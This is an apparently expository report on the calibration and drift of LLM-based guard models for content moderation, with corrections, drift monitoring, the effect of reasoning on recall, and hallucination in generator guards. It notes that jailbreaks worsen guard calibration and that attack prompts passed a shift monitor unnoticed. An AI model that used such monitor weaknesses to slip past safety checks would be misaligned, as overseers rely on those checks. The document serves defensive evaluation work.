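| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.095, so the ECE is 9.5%. This guard is overconfident in every bin.

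A guard with a low expected calibration error (ECE) isn't necessarily useful. If 0.01% of exchanges are harmful, a guard that labels every exchange safe with 99.99% confidence has an ECE of zero and catches nothing. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 12.7% and missed 54% of the harmful items, while Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 16.8%, but missed only 7.5%. The overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on one class. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, most of which it wrongly flagged.

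Rescaling the scores can repair calibration, but it leaves the prompts in the same order, so it can't fix a guard model that scores harmless prompts above harmful ones.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. WildGuard averaged 14.4% on prompts, and MD-Judge averaged 11.4% on responses.

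Attacks made calibration worse. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on plain harmful requests from the HarmBench test suite, but 46.2% on a related set that included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. For Llama Guard 2, ECE ranged from 5.8% on responses from Qwen to 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. These groups contained only 62 and 33 responses, so the exact figures are unreliable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

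Newer guards aren't clearly better calibrated. In tests by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75% against 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 12.7%, worse than its predecessor's 9.5%. It also did much worse on negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, scoring 1.69 against 0.47.

Training can improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to respond consistently to paraphrases reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one benchmark, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%. Hu found that four dedicated guards had an average ECE of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models, although all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

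These studies compare datasets at one point in time. They suggest what may happen when traffic changes, but none followed a deployed guard over several months.

### What causes drift

The effect of a change depends partly on whether the guard is a trained classifier or a prompted generator. A prompted generator is a general-purpose language model that receives the policy and the content in its prompt and writes a judgment. It has not been trained on labelled examples of that policy.

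| What changes | Trained classifier | Prompted generator |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Scores reflect the base rate in the training data | Any stated probabilities reflect an unknown base rate |
| Kinds of content | Affected | Affected |
| Version of the guarded model | Severe for activation probes; text classifiers see a new style of answer | Sees a new style of answer |
| Policy | Needs new labels and usually retraining | Needs new instructions, which it may not follow |
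| The guard itself | Changes when the developer retrains it | Changes with a new model version or a reworded prompt |

New kinds of content can affect a small but important part of the traffic while the traffic as a whole looks stable. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a test using online comments over time in which signals of identity-based harm changed, but the overall drift measure never triggered an alarm.

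Updating the guarded model is most dangerous for classifiers that use the model's internal numbers. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents a text. They then simulated an update by adding noise to the embeddings and leaving the classifier unchanged. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about as good as guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the errors. Noise can push an embedding far onto the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, and the classifier is confident about any embedding far from the boundary.

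The noise was probably much larger than the turn of about 1 degree in the embedding's direction that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 dimensions, which would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. Real updates also tend to move similar texts in similar ways, unlike random noise. The experiment shows that high confidence can hide a failure, but it doesn't show that ordinary model updates cause one.

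When a platform changes its policy, the same content can need a different label. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 50,000 notes in which a policy change gives 10,000 notes a new label. A classifier that reproduced every old label would be wrong on a fifth of the dataset, and rescaling its scores would not fix this. Editing a prompt is easier than retraining, but it may not be enough. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image guards often detected risky content without reliably applying the new rules.

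Even a trivial edit to a generator's prompt can change which kind of error it mainly makes. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks and checked whether each model mainly raised false alarms or mainly missed harm. Rewording the instructions reversed this tendency in one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. A new model version can have a much larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, but a version with further training in reasoning flagged 17%. The reasoning version also had a lower expected calibration error (11% compared with 37%), although reasoning can push a guard's confidence to extremes in other cases.

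### Correcting for a changed base rate

A changed base rate is the one source of drift with an exact correction. Suppose a share π₀ of the training data was harmful, but the share in real traffic is π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are its likelihood ratio times π / (1 − π). If harmful texts still look like the harmful texts in the training data, and harmless ones like the harmless ones, the likelihood ratio stays the same. The operator only has to replace the old base rate with the new one:

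new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With balanced training data, π₀/(1 − π₀) is 1. If 1% of traffic is harmful, π/(1 − π) is 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. Only items scoring above 0.99 would be more likely harmful than harmless.

If only the share of harmful content changes, a guard's recall and false positive rate at a given threshold stay the same, because each depends only on the scores within one class. Precision changes, and the best guard may change too. In Hu's comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was the best choice on balanced data if misses and false alarms were weighted equally, but OLMo-2-7B was better when at most 5% of content was harmful, because it raised fewer false alarms.

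The correction also carries over any existing calibration error. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds keeps its size when the base rate changes. For example, if only 80% of items scored 0.9 were harmful in the balanced data, the formula gives 8.3% at a 1% base rate, but the true figure is 3.9%.

The operator often doesn't know the new base rate either. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled data. They correct all the scores using a first guess at the rate, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate settles. In a test with artificial data, the method estimated 14.7% when the true rate was 10%. An error of almost five percentage points would make the estimate useless for harms that occur in well under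 1% of traffic.

A simpler estimate starts from the share of traffic that the guard flags, q. Since q = πR + (1 − π)F, where R is recall and F is the false positive rate,

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

This estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate when harm is rare. Suppose the true base rate is 0.01%, recall is 90%, and the operator believes the false positive rate is 1% when it has risen to 1.1%. The formula then gives a base rate of about 0.12%, or twelve times the true rate.

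### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling corrects a guard that is too confident in both directions. It divides the log-odds z by a number T, the temperature, before converting them back to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every score closer to 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because odds of 9 to 1 become √9 to 1, or 3 to 1. The operator picks the temperature that makes the true labels in a sample most probable.

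Hu found that the six general-purpose models needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and that scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This was close to a best case, because the labelled sample and the test items came from the same benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to other datasets. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. When they instead used 100 labelled examples from the same source as one of the test sets, Llama Guard 3's ECE on that set's prompts fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, whereas the XSTest temperature only lowered it to 20.4%. A small sample from the same source as the test data can therefore help, but most of the error may remain.

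Temperature scaling can't correct a bias towards one label, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It does change which items pass any other threshold. For example, an operator who scales scores with T = 2 but keeps flagging items above 0.9 will flag only those that originally scored above about 0.988.

Contextual calibration tries to remove a guard's bias towards one label without using labelled data. The operator needs access to the guard's prompt and label probabilities. They give the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treat any preference for one label as bias. For each real input, they divide each label's probability by the probability the guard gave that label on the content-free input, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

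Llama Guard 3 gave an input containing only a space a 90.5% probability of being safe, which leaves 9.5% for unsafe. Suppose it then gives a real prompt a 40% probability of being unsafe. Dividing the prompt's probabilities by those for the space gives 0.40/0.095 = 4.21 for "unsafe" and 0.60/0.905 = 0.66 for "safe". After rescaling these to sum to 1, the corrected probability of being unsafe is 86%. Like the base-rate correction, this multiplies the odds by a constant, so it can change verdicts but not the order in which prompts are ranked.

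In tests by Liu and colleagues, contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts from 16.1% to 15.4%, and its ECE on the jailbreak set from 46.2% to 36.3%. But it made calibration worse elsewhere, raising Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses from 24.0% to 30.6% and WildGuard's average on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a prompt containing only a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it would flag any prompt to which it had given more than a 0.5% probability of harm. The method goes wrong here because a blank prompt really is safe, so confidence that it is safe isn't necessarily a bias.

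Batch calibration estimates a classifier's bias from its average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs, instead of from its prediction on a single space. If most of the batch really is harmful, or really is harmless, the method can mistake that imbalance for bias. On a benchmark with only harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.6% to 24.9%. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so batch calibration could cause the opposite error there and make the classifier overestimate the probability of harm.

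### Detecting drift with few labels

Operators know when they replace a model or edit a prompt, so they can run a stored set of labelled examples through the old and new systems before the change goes live. This test takes little effort and can catch the kind of failure that Sahoo and colleagues simulated. It is much less useful for changes in traffic, because the stored examples don't include the new content.

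An operator can watch for changes in the guard's scores without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the change and raised no false alarm, either before the change or in a matching stream without one. But the test was easy because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones.

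Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In Leong's simulations, the monitor detected a change only when it affected about 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% change after about 930 inputs. A tenfold rise in harmful traffic, from 0.01% to 0.1%, would be far smaller than either change. Ordinary variety in traffic also causes false alarms. The first monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a more varied mix of harmless prompts, and fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold on representative traffic.

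A change in a classifier's scores doesn't show whether its accuracy has fallen, and accuracy can also fall while the scores look the same. Leong streamed 22 attack prompts that had fooled one classifier. Most of them scored like ordinary safe traffic, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

People therefore have to label a random sample of exchanges to find out whether a guard still works. If a fraction π of exchanges is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains no harmful ones is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/π. When 1% of exchanges are harmful, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of including at least one. When 0.01% are harmful, the sample has to be about 30,000, which takes about 250 hours to label at 30 seconds each.

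Measuring recall takes a much larger sample. The operator needs roughly 35 harmful examples to estimate a recall of about 90% to within ten percentage points. To include that many, a random sample would need about 3,500 exchanges if 1% of exchanges are harmful, and 350,000 if 0.01% are.

An operator can check calibration with much less labelling by sampling some scores more heavily than others. Suppose items that score about 0.9 have a corrected probability of 8.3% of being harmful. A random sample of 200 of these items should include about 17 harmful ones, and a count below 9 or above 24 would suggest that the calibration has changed.

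Finding misses still takes many labels. With 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate and a 0.01% base rate, only about one in 99,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful, so it would take about 300,000 labels to be 95% sure of finding one. If 80% of misses were among the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged exchanges, about 3,750 labels from that group would be enough. But sampling only that group would miss attacks that cause the classifier to score harmful text very low, so some of the sample should still come from all unflagged traffic.

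Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful, an audit of 10,000 exchanges, only one of them harmful, will produce about ten false positives. A second reviewer should therefore check every exchange the first labels as harmful.

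## What reasoning before the verdict does to accuracy and confidence

Developers build guards that reason before giving a verdict because they believe the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate. But the reasoning also tends to push the guard's confidence scores close to certainty, whether the verdict is right or wrong. This makes it hard to find a threshold that stops false alarms without letting harmful items through.

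### One model, with and without reasoning

*Reasoning's Razor* (Apple, October 2025) measured this effect by running models in two modes, one that gives a verdict immediately and one that reasons first. The models had to detect unsafe prompts and responses, and to detect hallucinations by deciding whether a reference text supports an answer. Five were ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three were built for reasoning, such as QwQ-32B. The researchers also tested models with extra training for one of the tasks, including a Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on the public dataset from *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), in which each labelled example comes with written reasoning.

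To get a score between 0 and 1 in either mode, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, stopping just before the verdict. They then took the probabilities the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to 1. In the reasoning mode, they first let the model finish its reasoning.

The table gives results for safety detection, averaged over nine benchmarks. Recall is at a 1% false positive rate.

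| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall with reasoning | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

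Reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by almost four points but cut its recall by about two-thirds. Reasoning also lowered recall for all eight models without guard training, but its effect on accuracy was less consistent. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the smallest of the eight and changed by less than three points for the other seven, falling for two of them.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. To flag no more than 1% of harmless items, an operator has to raise the threshold enough to remove over 90% of these false alarms. That works only if false alarms score lower than correct flags, but with reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, the model gave many more scores between 0.3 and 0.7 and was less confident when it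 was wrong.

The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each token and asked for a verdict. For one safe prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the average includes only items that ended as false alarms. The scores over all items are better evidence that reasoning makes a model's scores more extreme.

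### Why a single chain gives an extreme score

A guard could write many different chains of reasoning r about the same text x. Its overall probability for a verdict y is the average over all of them, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

A guard that reasons once reports p(y | x, r), the probability of verdict y given prompt x and the one reasoning chain r it wrote. Suppose 70% of its chains about a prompt end with a 0.99 probability of harm and 30% end with 0.01. Any single chain then gives 0.99 or 0.01, while the average over chains, 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, is a fair measure of the guard's uncertainty.

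This affects ranking as well as calibration. Suppose the chains for some harmful items split this way, with 70% ending at 0.99, and the chains for 10% of harmless items split the other way, with 30% ending at 0.99. A guard that reasons once per item will score 3% of all harmless items at 0.99, the same score it gives most of the ambiguous harmful ones. No threshold can keep the false positive rate to 1% without missing those harmful items. Averaging each item's score over many chains would give about 0.30 for the ambiguous harmless items and 0.70 for the harmful ones, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

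Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the same narrowing in models that grade other models' answers. They asked GPT-4o to score answers from 1 to 9 and measured how widely it spread its probability over the nine scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The narrower spread often hurt performance, and judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the probability-weighted mean of the nine scores. The researchers attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty.

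Extreme scores do little damage when confident mistakes are rare enough. On CovidQA, a hallucination benchmark in *Reasoning's Razor*, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. At 3%, which is high enough to allow all of those false alarms, recall with reasoning reached 93.2%. On XSTest, by contrast, the fine-tuned safety model with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful responses at the default threshold but flagged 17.9% of harmless ones, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero. XSTest has fewer than 500 responses, so a handful of near-certain mistakes was enough to reduce recall to zero.

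### Confidence stated in words

An operator who can't see a model's internal probabilities may ask it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works badly when the limit on false positives is strict. *Reasoning's Razor* tested QwQ-32B at a 1% false positive rate. Without reasoning, recall was 30.6% using the probability of the verdict word and 10.0% using the model's stated confidence. With reasoning, the figures were 16.8% and 15.5%, so stated confidence improved a little but was still the worse score. Stated confidence gave a recall of zero on five of the nine benchmarks without reasoning and on four with it.

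The two kinds of score ranked items in a similar order, with average rank correlations above 0.8. The problem seems to be that models output only a few different numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Suppose a model outputs 95% confidence of harm for 3% of harmless items and 60% of harmful ones. A threshold of 95% would exceed a 1% limit on false positives, and one just above 95% would miss all of those harmful items.

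### Training the same model both ways

Na tested whether teaching a guard to reason makes it more accurate. Using the GuardReasoner dataset of about 127,000 examples, Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict, keeping everything else the same. The average F1 on 13 public test sets was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Na trained each version three times, and results varied by up to 0.4 points between runs, so this difference is too small to be meaningful.

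On T5-base, an older model, the version without reasoning scored seven points higher. Na gives this result less weight because models of that type may have trouble generating a long text before a verdict for reasons unrelated to moderation. LeanGuard, a small encoder that writes no text, averaged 82.90%, slightly above the released GuardReasoner models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

LeanGuard also had a recall of 44.8% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. These numbers are similar to those in Apple's *Reasoning's Razor*, but the comparison is much less controlled. LeanGuard is a different kind of model from the reasoning guard, has newer pretraining, and processes text in both directions. *Reasoning's Razor* is better evidence that reasoning itself lowers recall, because it changes only the reasoning mode.

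The two studies' accuracy results conflict, probably because they compare different things. The Apple researchers seem to have run a single fine-tuned model in both modes. Its training examples all contained reasoning, so it had not been trained to give a verdict without reasoning, which may have lowered its accuracy in that mode. Na trained a separate copy for each mode, which is the fairer test for a developer deciding how to train a guard. But that test used one small model, a single pass through the data, and a training method that adjusts only a small fraction of the weights.

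Both studies also used the GuardReasoner dataset to fine-tune their models, and other training data might give different results. The dataset is unlikely to be the only cause of the loss of recall, since the models without guard training showed it too.

Na also tested how wrong labels in the training data affect LeanGuard. With 10% of the labels corrupted, its F1 fell from 83.0% to 82.2%, about level with the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner trained on clean labels. With 30% corrupted, it fell to 80.6%. A label-only T5 model lost F1 almost twice as fast. This is a good sign for encoders, because real training sets contain many mistakes. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels, so the test doesn't show that reasoning guards are more fragile.

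### Reasoning after the verdict is settled

If reasoning doesn't improve the verdict, the verdict may already be fixed before the guard starts reasoning. To test this, Na had a reasoning guard write several chains of reasoning for each input and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier on the guard's internal state when it gave its verdict, then applied the classifier to the states near the start and in the middle of the reasoning. The classifier's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

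*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) repeated the resampling test on a guard for text and images. Two reasoning chains about the same input led to different verdicts for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images. Longer chains were no more likely to be correct. Models that decide whether to refuse a request may behave similarly. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that once a reasoning model had written a short opening, different continuations mostly ended in the decision it had already made.

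One plausible cause is the training data. To create GuardReasoner's examples, Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked it to write reasoning steps that fit those labels. A guard trained on such text learns to justify a label, but its training includes no examples of reasoning that starts with a wrong first impression and corrects it.

However, agreement between chains is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasoning steps don't matter. A model that works out a sum step by step also reaches the same answer almost every time, and its steps clearly matter. The classifier's flat average confidence is suggestive, but an average can stay the same while confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others. The strongest evidence is that Na's two copies of Llama were equally accurate.

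Reasoning can change verdicts in models without guard training. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered immediately. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 other safe items. Its overall accuracy on safety still fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must have missed many more harmful items. Reasoning seems to have made this model more lenient without making it better at telling safe items from harmful ones.

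### Whether averaging over chains would help

Sampling several chains and averaging their scores, instead of relying on one chain, could give useful intermediate scores to many more inputs than the 5% whose verdicts change under a majority vote. When chains split 70 to 30, a single chain disagrees with the majority only 30% of the time. If about 17% of inputs split this way and the chains agreed on all the rest, the vote would still reverse only 5% of verdicts, but averaging would give all 17% intermediate scores. Averaging wouldn't help with inputs whose chains all end at 0.99, because their average is also 0.99.

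Whether averaging over many chains would restore recall at a 1% false alarm limit depends on how often the chains agree on false alarms. The fine-tuned model in *Reasoning's Razor* flagged 15.3% of harmless items. If its chains agreed on even a tenth of these, about 1.5% of harmless items would keep near-certain scores, which is more than the limit allows. The operator would then have to rely on tiny differences between scores such as 0.990 and 0.999. Averaging would probably help somewhat, but it is unlikely to close the gap with a guard that doesn't reason. Neither Na nor the Apple researchers measured recall after averaging, and Wang and colleagues say they did not try it.

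Estimating a judge's probabilities from repeated samples would also take a lot of compute. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a test that did this with eight samples for each of 910 records of web agents at work, which took more than 7,200 generations. Even eight samples give only a rough estimate. If 70% of a judge's reasoning chains end in one verdict and 30% in the other, the share of samples that call the item harmful will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

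### Partial remedies

In *Reasoning's Razor*, the Apple researchers tried a combination that takes less compute. They averaged a model's score with reasoning and its score without, which needs only one short pass more than reasoning alone. Suppose two items both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.9 and 0.6 without it. Their combined scores are 0.945 and 0.795, so the operator can tell them apart again.

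On CovidQA, combining the scores produced with and without reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. The gains were smaller on safety detection. For the five ordinary language models, the combination's accuracy was at most about one point below that of the better mode, and its recall ranged from three points lower to one point higher than without reasoning. An operator who already runs the model with reasoning should therefore probably combine the two scores, but adding reasoning does little for an operator who cares only about recall at a strict false positive limit.

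The researchers also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning, asking for 90% certainty raised recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Recall without reasoning changed less but remained higher overall.

### The case for reasoning guards

Liu, Gao and colleagues report a much larger benefit from reasoning than Na found. They trained guards on the same prompts and labels, with and without written reasoning. Including the reasoning raised average F1 from 74.7% to 81.0% at 1 billion parameters, and from 67.5% to 83.3% at 8 billion.

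The guards without reasoning were suspiciously weak. They got worse as they got larger. The largest scored 56.6% at recognising refusals, while a guard of the same size trained on one of the four source datasets scored 87.7%. Na's label-only version of the 1-billion-parameter model reached 81.4% on nearly the same data, which would remove the whole advantage of reasoning at that size. A similar check at 8 billion parameters would be useful, because the reported gain there is almost 16 points.

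Reasoning also helped GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model with no guard training. When Liu, Gao and colleagues asked it to think step by step, its average F1 rose from 73.7% to 78.6%. The older GPT-4 gained only 0.3 points from the same instruction.

A written argument can be useful even if it doesn't affect the verdict, because a person can check it. Three annotators used GuardReasoner's verdicts and explanations to review the benchmark items where it disagreed with the official label. After they corrected the labels, the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. This suggests that many benchmark labels are wrong, but the corrections were biased in GuardReasoner's favor, because the annotators reviewed only that model's apparent errors and read its explanations before deciding.

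How much time reasoning adds depends on the setting. GuardReasoner's largest version writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the label-only guard, but in batches on fast hardware it took only about 2.6 times as long. A guard that checks live answers can't always wait for a batch. When Na timed single verdicts, a reasoning guard for text and images took about ten seconds, while a guard that only returns a score took 68 milliseconds.

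### Policies with several steps

Most moderation benchmarks ask whether a text is harmful, and the text itself often contains the evidence. Reasoning should help more when a guard has to combine several rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of task, built from 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies. At the easiest level, the guard can check each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. In one example, a chatbot's answer would normally comply with a rule, but the user has asked about including a person's location data, which triggers a requirement for written consent. The hardest level rewrites the policies with invented concepts, so the guard can't rely on prior knowledge about safety.

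The guard has to name every rule that a conversation violates and no others. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models and guards tested, did this in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. The falling scores show that combining rules is hard, but not whether more reasoning would help.

*LPG* (2026) gives more direct evidence that reasoning can help guards apply the policy they receive. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and checked whether the guard's verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. DynaGuard-8B may have learned to recognise content that usually breaks rules, the kind of shortcut that ordinary classifiers learn.

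*PolicyShiftGuard* reports the opposite for images. Guards that reasoned first did consistently worse than guards that gave the verdict immediately, even though they too had to apply written policies.

A guard may not need to reason about every policy before giving a verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a guard with 4 billion parameters that learns to decide for each policy whether to reason first. On policies supplied at the time of use, its F1 was 88.2%, close to the 88.8% of Gemma-4-26B, a much larger general-purpose model. The guard had to be trained to skip unnecessary reasoning, and when the researchers removed one part of the reward, it soon reasoned about nearly every policy.

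The loss of recall may also shrink as models grow. In *Reasoning's Razor*, reasoning lowered the hallucination detector Lynx's recall at a 1% false positive rate by 11 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and by 3 points in the 70-billion-parameter version. SafePyramid can't show whether this holds for newer models such as GPT-5.5, because it scores the list of rules a model names, which has no threshold to adjust.

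## How generators fail

A generator can make mistakes in any of the text that accompanies its verdict. A guard's report may quote words the user never wrote, cite a rule that isn't in the policy, or describe a step that an agent never took. Researchers usually call these fabrications hallucinations.

### Why language models fabricate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace fabrication to a classification problem. They start with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text from a large corpus. For each prompt c, they divide the plausible answers into a set of valid answers, V_c, and a set of errors, E_c, and test whether the model can tell the two apart. Half of the test items are valid answers, in the same proportions as in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The model labels an answer valid if it gives that answer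 a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt.

If the training data contains no errors, the rate at which the model writes wrong answers has a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − max|V_c| / |E| − δ

The term max|V_c| / |E| is small when every prompt has far more wrong answers than valid ones. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it labels valid and those answers' share of the training data.

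The factor of 2 appears because valid answers are only half of the test. If the model fails to recognise valid answers that make up 30% of the training data, its misclassification rate rises by 15 percentage points. A calibrated model also assigns about 30% of its own probability to answers below the threshold. Almost all of this goes to errors, because there are few valid answers and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

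Birthdays make a good numerical case. Suppose the training data always answers a question about someone's birthday with a date. A base model has learned the birthdays of 60% of the people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the others. Each prompt has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". For an unfamiliar person, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels even the right date an error. This affects 40% of the valid half of the test, which makes the misclassification rate 20%. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero:

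error rate ≥ 2 × 0.20 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 39.5%

The actual error rate is 0.4 × 364/365, or about 39.9%, so the bound is very close here.

The model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Its misclassification rate would still be 20%, but it would assign 40% of its probability to "I don't know", which never occurs in the training data. That would raise δ to 0.4 and push the lower bound below zero. Fabrication is therefore inevitable only for a calibrated base model, and further training can reduce it.

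Kalai and colleagues argue that further training often fails to stop models from guessing when they are unsure, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being correct scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, on average.

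### What the theorem implies for a checker

The theorem doesn't imply that a generator gives twice as many wrong verdicts as a classifier. When each prompt has exactly one correct answer out of C, Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × (lowest misclassification rate for that type of model)

With two options, "safe" and "unsafe", the factor is 1, so this bound does not show that choosing between the two words is harder than the matching classification task.

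The doubling matters for anything else the guard writes, because a claim about a court ruling or a chemical, like one about a birthday, usually has many more false versions than true ones. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for facts with no pattern to learn, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data.

Legal citations fit this prediction. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents in 189 exam answers by three older models. The models invented or misstated 66.9% of the precedents but only 14.8% of the laws, perhaps because a typical precedent appears less often in training data than a typical article of law. Overall, 34.7% of o3's references were false, falling to 22.8% when it was given example answers and the text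 of the law.

Newer models don't always do better. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts, and GPT-5.1 invented citations at a significantly higher rate than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

A quotation from the text under review is much easier to verify, because anyone can search the text for it. The misclassification rate can therefore be close to zero, in which case the theorem sets no meaningful lower bound on errors and doesn't explain why a guard would misquote an exchange it has just processed.

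### Invented evidence from model judges

Few studies directly measure how often model judges invent quotations, since most count wrong verdicts. The closest figures concern faults reported by only one judge. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models checked an AI dental hygiene coach's responses for hallucinations, using 200 responses from each of two small models. They flagged between 3.5% and 39% of responses, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the response.

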